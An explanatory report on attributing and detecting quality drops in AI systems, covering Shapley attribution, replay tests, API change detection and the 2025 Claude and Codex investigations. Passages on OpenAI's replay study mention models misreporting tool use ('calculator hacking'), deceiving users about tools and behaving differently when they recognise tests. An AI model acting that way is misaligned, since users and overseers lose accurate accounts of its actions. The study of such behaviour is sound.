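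Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. On synthetic data with the correct graph, it attributed the change in performance to the mechanisms they had changed. With a wrong graph, it split the change between two mechanisms when only the relation between input and outcome had changed. In another test, they altered between one and six mechanisms behind artificial images of faces and checked whether the largest Shapley shares belonged to the altered ones. This was true about 90% of the time, but only 72% when two mechanisms had changed. Part of the error arose because some of the altered mechanisms barely affected the model.

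They also trained a model on patients from the US Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Retraining with added data on older Midwestern patients reduced the loss of performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern data or on both regions combined, because only 250 Southern records were available. On tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images.

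The estimates need a lot of data. In a synthetic case where the true share for the changed relation was 0.169, the typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 samples, which is larger than the share. The error was about 0.12 with 10,000 samples and about 0.04 with 50,000. Zhang and colleagues call their health studies only a proof of concept.

Averaging prevents anyone from changing the shares by choosing a favourable order, and the shares still add up to the total. But it splits the 0.8-point interaction equally between the two causes, which hides that the two changes made each other worse. Biewen suggests reporting the interaction separately, which gives 6 points for the mix alone, 7.2 for degradation alone and 0.8 for the interaction.

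The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the causes. Suppose a request must pass through three stages, and each stage goes from always working to working half the time, independently of the others. Success falls from 100% to 12.5%. If the analyst treats the stages as three separate causes, each gets a third of the fall, or 29.2 percentage points. If the analyst counts the last two stages as one cause, the first stage's share rises to 31.3 points, although its failure rate is the same in both cases.

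Zhou and colleagues object that when only one causal order is correct, the Shapley method "averages over impossible orders". Suppose the company's logs show a faulty release in March and the arrival of hard requests in April. The release then lowered performance by 7.2 points and the new mix of requests lowered it by another 6.8, but the Shapley average matches neither drop. The alternative they tested against also had trouble with small samples. Monthly comparisons of about 30 daily figures gave such unstable results that the researchers used yearly comparisons for their real sales data.

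For many decisions, the company needs neither an order nor an average. Reversing the release today would gain 8 points, measured on the new mix of requests that users now send. Returning to the old mix would gain the current assistant 6.8 points. These gains add up to 14.8 points because both include the interaction, which is a problem only if someone presents them as shares of the 14-point fall.

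### Whether changed inputs excuse the system

If the new mix of requests alone had lowered the assistant's success rate to 75%, the framework would show no degradation. But 2,500 of every 10,000 requests would now fail, up from 1,900, and knowing that similar requests failed at the same rate last year doesn't help the users affected.

Whether requests are "harder" also depends partly on the system. Requests about large codebases count as hard because this assistant often fails on them, but another assistant might not. If changed inputs explain the drop in performance, the weakness existed before the drop and now affects more people.

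Wang's framework attaches actions to each composition effect, so it doesn't treat composition as a reason to do nothing. But managers who read the label "explained by composition" may conclude that the matter is closed, particularly after step 3, for which Wang names no remedy.

A drop in a safety metric can matter even when changed inputs explain all of it, because some of the inputs come from people looking for weaknesses. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of most prohibited requests but only 60% of one unusual kind. If the unusual kind grows from 1% to 20% of prohibited requests, the overall block rate falls from 98.6% to 91.2%. The change in mix explains the whole fall and leaves a residual gap of zero, but the safeguard now misses 880 of every 10,000 prohibited requests instead of 139.

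The mix of inputs changed because people found a gap and are using it, so the shift in inputs is itself the incident. This also violates Zhang and colleagues' assumption that shifts in different mechanisms are independent. The block rate fell by only 7.5%, so a company with a 15% threshold would not open an investigation, even though the number of misses had risen more than sixfold. For rare failures, the company should set the threshold on the failure rate or the number of failures.

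The remedy still depends on the cause. If an update weakened the safeguard, the company can reverse it, but that won't help if people have discovered an old gap, which the company then has to close. In the intensive-care study, data aimed at the identified cause helped more than general retraining. Singh and colleagues found something similar with a model trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana to predict who has public health insurance. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, using the variables their tests had flagged, raised it to 0.748 and avoided much of the harm that general retraining did to some other people. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the overall advantage is uncertain.

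Attribution is therefore worth doing to find out what to fix, but whether the company must act depends on how much harm the failures cause.

### Reporting every component

The simplest alternative to the stopping rule is to calculate all the components every time and report them with their uncertainty. With 10,000 graded requests in each period, the coding assistant's results would look like this:

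| Component | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mix effect | 6.0 points | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Real degradation | 8.0 points | 6.7 to 9.3 |
| Degradation relative to the 75% benchmark | 10.7% | 9.1% to 12.3% |

These intervals assume independent requests, correct labels and an unchanged scoring standard. A manager can hardly conclude from this table that a change in the mix of requests explains the fall.

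Cai and colleagues already report a standard error for every part of their decomposition. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, provide confidence intervals for more detailed attributions, including Shapley shares. In the simplest case, their benchmark combines two estimates:

benchmark = average of g(x) over current requests + average of w(x) × [y − g(x)] over old requests

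Here g(x) is a model's prediction of how often the old system would have succeeded on request x, w(x) is the importance weight and y is the recorded result. The second average corrects errors in the predictions. The benchmark is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. The method still requires overlapping inputs, a known causal order among the variables, and no unrecorded factor that differs between the periods and influences both the inputs and the outcome.

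### A threshold for the residual gap

The company could also set a threshold on the adjusted fall and check it every period, whether or not the overall score has breached its threshold. The threshold on the adjusted fall can be tighter because ordinary changes in the mix don't affect it. A 5% threshold would catch all three cases in the earlier table, including the one in which the overall success rate fell by only 0.4 points.

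Changing the rule would require more grading. With 500 graded requests per period instead of 10,000, the interval for the original example's adjusted fall would run from about 3.5% to 17.9%, so the company could not confirm that the fall exceeded 5%. A breach would not prove that the assistant had got worse, since a stricter judge or an unrecorded input can produce the same gap, but it would lead to an investigation that the present rule prevents.

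### Running the tests in parallel

Singh and colleagues already run their tests for changed inputs and for a changed relation side by side, so a positive result on one does not stop the other from running. This helped when they studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. The model lost 6.1% of its accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. In one group, which made up 41.8% of the patients at the second hospital, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

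Both tests gave a positive result, and both pointed most strongly to the number of emergency visits. When both tests point to the same variable, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted the number differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss in any group. An investigator who had stopped at changed inputs could have concluded that the new hospital simply had different patients, and left the fault in the data.

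Parallel tests create more chances for a false alarm, so the company has to correct for that. They may also point to several causes, which makes the report less tidy than one with a single verdict.

### Acting before the cause is clear

The company can protect its users before any of these methods finishes. Leest and colleagues mention that, when performance appears to have fallen, operators can switch to a fallback and warn the people who rely on the predictions. An AI company could also return to an earlier version, disable one tool, or have people review the riskiest actions. In lending, Wang similarly allows for temporary limits on the volume of new products.

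An early response should be easy to reverse and in proportion to the possible harm, because if the fall turns out to be noise, the company will have withdrawn a working feature for nothing. If the assistant's success rate on routine code has fallen by a few points, the company can usually wait for better evidence. If the assistant has started deleting users' files, the company should restrict the assistant's permissions that day. Before changing anything, the company should save the settings, the software versions and a sample of recent requests, or the emergency measure may destroy the evidence needed to identify the cause.

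## Running the same inputs again

Reweighting estimates how well the old system would have done on today's requests. A company that has kept the old system can measure this directly by running it on those requests and grading the answers.

A lender can put old applications through a new scorecard, but it can't lend to last year's borrowers again under this year's conditions to see who defaults. With an AI system, the outcome being measured is the system's answer, so the company can get a new one from the same input whenever it is willing to pay for the computation and grading.

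### Two systems, two sets of requests

The full experiment takes a sample of stored requests from each period and runs both samples through both versions of the system. If the coding assistant's old version still succeeds on 90% of routine requests and 60% of hard ones, the company would get these results:

| | Reference-period requests | Current requests | Effect of the new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
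| Old system | 81.0% | 75.0% | −6.0 points |
| New system | 73.8% | 67.0% | −6.8 points |
| Effect of the new system | −7.2 points | −8.0 points | |

Each row shows one system and each column one set of requests, so only the system can explain the difference within a column. The figures match those from the mix adjustment, but the company did not have to sort requests into segments or estimate weights.

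Replay and the mix adjustment give different answers when the requests within a segment have changed. Suppose today's hard requests are harder than last year's, and the old system solves only 50% of them, so it scores 70% on current requests overall. Replay then attributes 3 points of the fall to the new system and 11 to the requests, while the mix adjustment would still show 8 points of degradation.

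Replay also works for requests with no earlier counterpart. In the example where these made up 20% of traffic, reweighting could only place the benchmark between 60.8% and 80.8%. If the old system solves 45% of these requests on replay, the benchmark is 60.8 + 0.2 × 45 = 69.8%, and the fall to 67% is 2.8 points.

The company should grade all four runs with the same judge at the same time, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the scoring standard for a change in the system. It also has to restore the whole old serving stack, not only the weights. If it runs the old weights on today's servers and the server software caused the drop, both versions will do badly and the company will wrongly blame the requests.

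The effect of the new requests includes any change in what counts as a correct answer. If a library has renamed a function, both versions of the model may fail on current requests that use it. To keep the periods separate, the company should run and grade each request with the library versions that were current when it arrived.

If the old system no longer exists, the company can still get three of the four results, provided it has kept the old answers. It regrades those answers (81%), runs the new system on the old requests (73.8%) and runs it on the current ones (67%). It can then attribute 7.2 points of the drop to the system and 6.8 to the requests. Without the fourth result, the old system's score on the current requests, the company can't tell how much it could gain today by going back to the old version.

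### Comparing answers one request at a time

When both versions answer the same requests, the company can compare them request by request. Suppose it runs both on 200 current requests.

| | New system succeeds | New system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old system succeeds | 124 | 26 |
| Old system fails | 10 | 40 |

The old system succeeds on 150 requests (75%) and the new one on 134 (67%). McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 36 requests on which the versions differ, and the new system does worse on 26 of them. If neither version were better, each of the 36 would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of 26 or more going against the new system would be 0.6%. The company therefore has good evidence of a decline.

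The 95% interval for the fall runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points. If the company had treated the two success rates as coming from separate samples, the interval would have run from −0.9 to 16.9 points. Without pairing, the company would need about 470 requests per version to get the same precision, because random variation in which requests were sampled would no longer cancel out.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of this test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has degraded its performance. They compared the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B with modified versions of itself on 25,282 benchmark questions. The table shows some of the results.

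| What changed | Questions whose grade flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different type of processor | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit numbers for weights and intermediate values | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit numbers for attention and its stored values | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit numbers for weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

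The third and fourth versions changed almost the same share of grades, but only the fourth lost accuracy. In the third, the gains and losses cancelled out, so a count of changed answers is a poor measure of degradation. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the test detected a fall of 0.29 points across 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025.

The 70B model with 4-bit weights scored 18% instead of 57%, but a spot check with different serving software found a much smaller drop. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the first software. The paired test had detected the drop, but finding a likely cause required a second run with one component replaced.

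The number of requests needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size δ with a one-sided 5% test,

N ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × (share of requests that flip) / δ²

If 10% of requests switch between success and failure from one version to the other, detecting a 2-point fall in the success rate takes about 1,550 requests, each run on both versions. If each version received different requests, it would take about 5,800 per version at a success rate near 75%.

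Requests on which both versions agree add nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out those that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. It was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two modified versions. This saves money when engineers expect small, diffuse damage. It is riskier for an operator looking for unknown faults, because the reduced test would miss a bug that breaks only requests the assistant has always solved.

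### When the old inputs have no grades

Before it replaces a model, a company may want to know whether the replacement will do worse on old inputs that nobody has labelled. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive a limit on this change, which is the difference within the first column of the two-by-two table. It applies when the new model was trained on shifted data:

|L_new − L_old| ≤ G_old + G_new + M + S

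L is each model's average loss on the old inputs. The two G terms measure how much worse each model does on fresh data than on its own training sample. M reflects how much the two models' outputs differ, and S reflects how far the training inputs have shifted and how sensitive the models are to such shifts.

In one experiment, researchers took an image classifier trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on paintings, which they chose to keep the two sets of inputs similar. As they went from 50 to 250 labelled paintings, the measured distance between the inputs fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs rose from 28 to 67, and the change in loss on the original photographs grew from 3.4 to 4.5, which a company monitoring only the inputs would have missed.

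The output distance was about fifteen times the actual change in loss, so the terms can't be treated as shares of a drop in performance. They are more useful for ranking updates. Across 20 candidate updates, a score based on M and S had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual harm. The guarantee doesn't cover concept drift, and the experiments used synthetic data and images. An operator that can grade answers to its old requests can measure the change and doesn't need a bound.

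### Replays of ChatGPT conversations

The largest published replay of real traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

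For GPT-5.4, the researchers could later compare the forecasts with live results and separate two sources of error.

| Comparison | Same in both | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on GPT-5.2's conversations against replay on GPT-5.4's own | Model and replay software | Inputs |
| Replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations against live results | Model and source of inputs | Replay and live environments |

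The largest forecast errors came mainly from imperfect copying of the live environment. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

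Anyone using replay to diagnose a drop should therefore also compare the live score with the replay score. Suppose the coding assistant scores 67% on live requests but 72% when the company replays the same requests on test servers. The replay may leave out something that makes the live task hard, or the live servers may have a fault that the test servers lack. If the live servers are at fault, the 5-point gap is degradation that the company's own tests can easily miss.

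The replays were useful as forecasts mainly where behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, in 11 of 20 categories they predicted the rate better than assuming it would stay the same. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, they did so in 8. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Someone comparing live rates before and after a new model's release could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the new model.

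### Tools and long sessions

A coding assistant reads files, runs tests and searches the web, so replaying a session requires a source for the results of these actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two options. The operator can feed the new model the tool outputs recorded in the original session, which is safe and takes few resources. But if the new model opens a file the old one didn't, there is no recorded output to return. The operator can instead let the model act on live systems, but it could do damage, and the results may differ because the world has changed since the first run.

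OpenAI tried a third option, using another language model to imitate the tools. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers replayed 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, the code repository as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to other sources. They then used a discriminator model to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Simulated sessions passed for real 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Few outside companies could reconstruct their users' repositories in such detail.

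Long sessions are also hard to test this way. In OpenAI's method, the new model writes only one reply, following a conversation that contains the old model's replies. A system that gradually loses track over forty turns may still do well, because it never has to continue from its own earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned rates of misbehaviour rather than success on long tasks.

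### Stored requests lose value

A set of requests saved in January gradually stops resembling what users send. The assistant may still pass 90% of them in December while failing at uses that didn't exist when the company chose the set. The company needs a frozen set to compare versions over long periods, and a fresh sample from each period to fill the other column of the table.

Stored requests may also enter a new model's training data, which would raise its score on them without making it better at anything else. OpenAI replays only the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models, so it could also train on those conversations. The company can check for this by comparing the new model's results on stored requests with its results on similar requests that arrived after its training data ended.

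Models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled ordinary benchmark tasks as evaluations almost 100% of the time. OpenAI reports that it gave the same label to 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of live ones. Replaying real requests therefore largely avoids the problem.

But real requests are private, so Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information in their study of ChatGPT. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and the Codex coding agent. For technical reasons, they excluded all conversations with attached files too, which for a coding assistant might remove most of the hard requests. Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. With 100,000 of these, from a dataset called WildChat, forecasts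 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replay does not help with very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A badly chosen set of test inputs can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on identical questions. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which some users took as proof of their impression that GPT-4 had got worse.

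All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

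Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, drawn at random.

| Test numbers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (later version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The score now fell 33 points instead of 95. The June version labeled almost 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it did little better than chance.

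The March version was doing more than guessing, though perhaps not much more. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score implies that it got about 70% of the composites right. About two-thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5, so a model could come close to that figure by checking only the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such numbers, which probably explains why the March version looked so much worse in their test.

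Much of the remaining fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt, which told it to think step by step. The March version did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually answered only yes or no, averaging 4 characters. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 8.6 points.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much, because prompts and software that used to work may fail. For an operator, a fall from 84% to 51% on a prompt that customers use is real degradation, even if a different prompt would restore the old result.

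A stored test set should include cases for each possible correct answer, and the company should report the results for each separately. A safety filter tested only on harmful requests would get a perfect score if an update made it block everything.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers who use a model through an API, a connection between their software and the provider's, usually can't run an old version after the provider withdraws it. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months. Customers may not know that a model has changed, but they can still send the same input repeatedly and watch for differences in the outputs.

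Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". They request one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests and compares two periods:

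S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recomputes it.

The researchers tested the method on 290 modified versions of five small open-weight models, including some with a single extra training step. AUC here is the chance that a modified model has a higher test statistic than an unmodified one.

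| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the cost.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. No provider confirmed any of them. The researchers report contacting four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how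 many other changes the method missed.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input tiny rounding differences can change which of the tied tokens it gives. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

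1. The customer sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one output.
2. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each output appears.
3. At every later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the outputs with the record.

If two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4. This would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so that result strongly suggests the model has changed.

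On modified open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that also used only outputs cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

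Neither method measures quality. The replacement at Together AI was a newer and larger model, which may well have given better answers. In the earlier study, one of the 37 suspected changes altered the tokens but not the probabilities attached to them, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converts text to tokens. To check quality, a customer who detects a change should run a set of graded requests and compare the new answers with saved ones, using the paired test.

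The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that the model hasn't changed. Both methods check the first token, so they could miss a change that only shortens answers, such as one a provider makes to save computation at busy times. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and treat them differently, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if customers found out would make this unattractive.

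## Three investigations of reported quality loss at Anthropic and OpenAI

A customer who notices that a model's outputs have changed can rarely find out why. The company that runs the model has the logs, the old software and the list of recent changes, but may still need weeks to find the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of three investigations into such changes. User complaints prompted all three, rather than a monitored score crossing its threshold.

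Neither company used Wang's four steps, so the results those steps would have produced are hypothetical. The success rates in the calculations are also hypothetical, because the companies' accounts don't include any.

### Claude, August to September 2025

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving stack.

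| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September (last platforms by 18 September) | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Errors in picking the likeliest tokens | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Haiku 3.5, probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

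The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

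Routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others using the same model in the same week saw nothing wrong.

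The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English reply might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault involved how Claude's software chooses the next token. It ranks the candidates by probability and keeps only the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. This happened because different parts of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch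 sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

At first the complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Users also had other reasons to be unhappy, because Anthropic had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged these problems in a post quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

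Anthropic writes that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct the line. A test that checks only the final program would count this as a success, even though the user waited longer and saw the mistake.

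Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't simply look up the failed exchanges and try to reproduce them.

The company diagnosed the faults in stages. In late August it announced that an update had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and that it had reversed the update. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because complaints about degraded quality often prove unfounded. Sonnet 4 had the same corruption until 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two more issues as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

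### What the credit steps would have made of the Claude faults

Under Wang's rule, the investigation would almost certainly have ended at step 1. The relative fall in an overall success rate equals the share of requests affected multiplied by the relative loss on those requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the fall would have been 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. It could have breached a 15% threshold only in that hour, and only if at least 94% of the misrouted requests that would otherwise have succeeded had failed. It could not have breached the 20% threshold that Wang used in simulations in any hour.

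A test for any fall at all would also have needed a very large sample. Suppose Sonnet 4 succeeded on 81% of correctly routed requests and 61% of misrouted ones. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall success rate would have dropped by 0.16 percentage points, and an 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 940,000 graded requests per period. Someone who knew which server had handled each request could have compared the two groups and had the same chance of detecting the 20-point gap with about 77 requests from each.

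Recording the server can make step 2 misleading, however. A validator who treats the two kinds of server as segments will see the wrong servers' share of traffic rise from 0.8% to 16%, while the success rate on each kind stays the same.

| | At first | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests on the wrong servers | 0.8% | 16% |
| Success on the right servers | 81% | 81% |
| Success on the wrong servers | 61% | 61% |
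| Overall success | 80.8% | 77.8% |

The mix effect would account for the entire 3-point fall, and the validator would report a routing fault as a change in composition. A company should use servers, hardware and software versions to locate a fault but never adjust the benchmark for them, because the adjustment is only fair for things that users bring to the system.

If the validator left out the server, steps 2 and 3 would show little change in the requests, and the whole gap would remain unexplained until step 4. Wang's remedies at that step are to recalibrate, review or rebuild the model, none of which would have repaired a router.

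### Codex, October 2025

OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, after public complaints increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's own use of the product and its main metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. Tibo (2025) published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report written with the Codex team.

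The team first made the system simpler and easier to observe. It moved all employees to the setup that customers use, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and began removing 80 more. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had processed the conversation. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, while a small group spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one.

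They found no single large cause. They did find several smaller ones:

- **Older hardware.** Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI withdrew.
- **Compaction.** When a session nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. A growing share of sessions used this feature, and tests confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session.
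- **A sampling bug.** A fault in the code that constrains the model's output made it switch languages in mid-sentence. OpenAI estimates that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- **File edits.** When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it in between.
- **More complex setups.** Users were connecting more external tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups.

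The investigation ruled out several possible causes. Tests of every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards showed no decline, and neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had caused one. Engineers also reviewed over 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model. They found that the interface now added two extra line breaks around the list of tools, but concluded that these were harmless.

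Two kinds of evidence supported the hardware finding. The team trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour, based on the hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. This would have been weak evidence by itself, because people served by older machines may differ from others in ways the data don't record. The team also ran the same tests on each type of hardware, which avoided that problem.

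### Changed use and a repairable weakness at once

OpenAI would have stopped at step 1 of the credit sequence because its main metrics showed no visible fall. If it had continued, compaction would have caused trouble at step 2. Suppose Codex succeeded in 80% of sessions without compaction and 65% of sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rose from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate would fall from 78.5% to 75.5%.

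| | Sessions with compaction | Success in those sessions | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 65% | 78.5% |
| After the change in use | 30% | 65% | 75.5% |
| After an improvement to compaction | 30% | 75% | 78.5% |

The change in use explains the whole 3-point fall, and repairing the system recovers all of it, so it isn't useful here to ask whether users or the system caused the fall. The typical number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, but more sessions used compaction. OpenAI had built that feature, and its first version could make summaries of summaries. OpenAI has since changed the software to avoid this and added a warning about long conversations.

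OpenAI did not report how large most of these effects were, so its findings can't be added up and compared with the complaints. The sampling bug could have lowered overall success by at most 0.25%. The other causes may account for most of what users noticed, or some of it may still be unexplained.

### A fault the Codex inquiry missed

At least one problem remained, which Fitch, an outside developer, reported to the project on 8 January 2026 and describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Before the main program started, a security routine deleted settings that tell other programs where to find shared software libraries. When Codex launched a tool for numerical work, the tool might fail to find its fast mathematics library and use a slow one without warning.

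In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should run on a graphics processor, but gives no timings. The faulty version came out on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI merged a repair 100 days later, on 9 January 2026, the day after the report. Fitch quotes a line from the version 0.80.0 release notes thanking him for the investigation.

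Fitch's account is partly self-promotion, with a section addressed to recruiters, and some of it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Fitch writes that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks without finding a root cause, whereas Tibo describes about a week of concentrated work that found several. The fault also can't explain the first complaints, which began two weeks before the faulty release.

The fault Fitch describes slowed users' tools but did not change the model. A slow tool can make a model look worse, particularly if the agent gives up on a calculation that should have finished. Tibo mentions complaints about slow tasks and describes the model repeating commands with longer and longer time limits. The fault could have caused some of this, though neither account establishes a connection.

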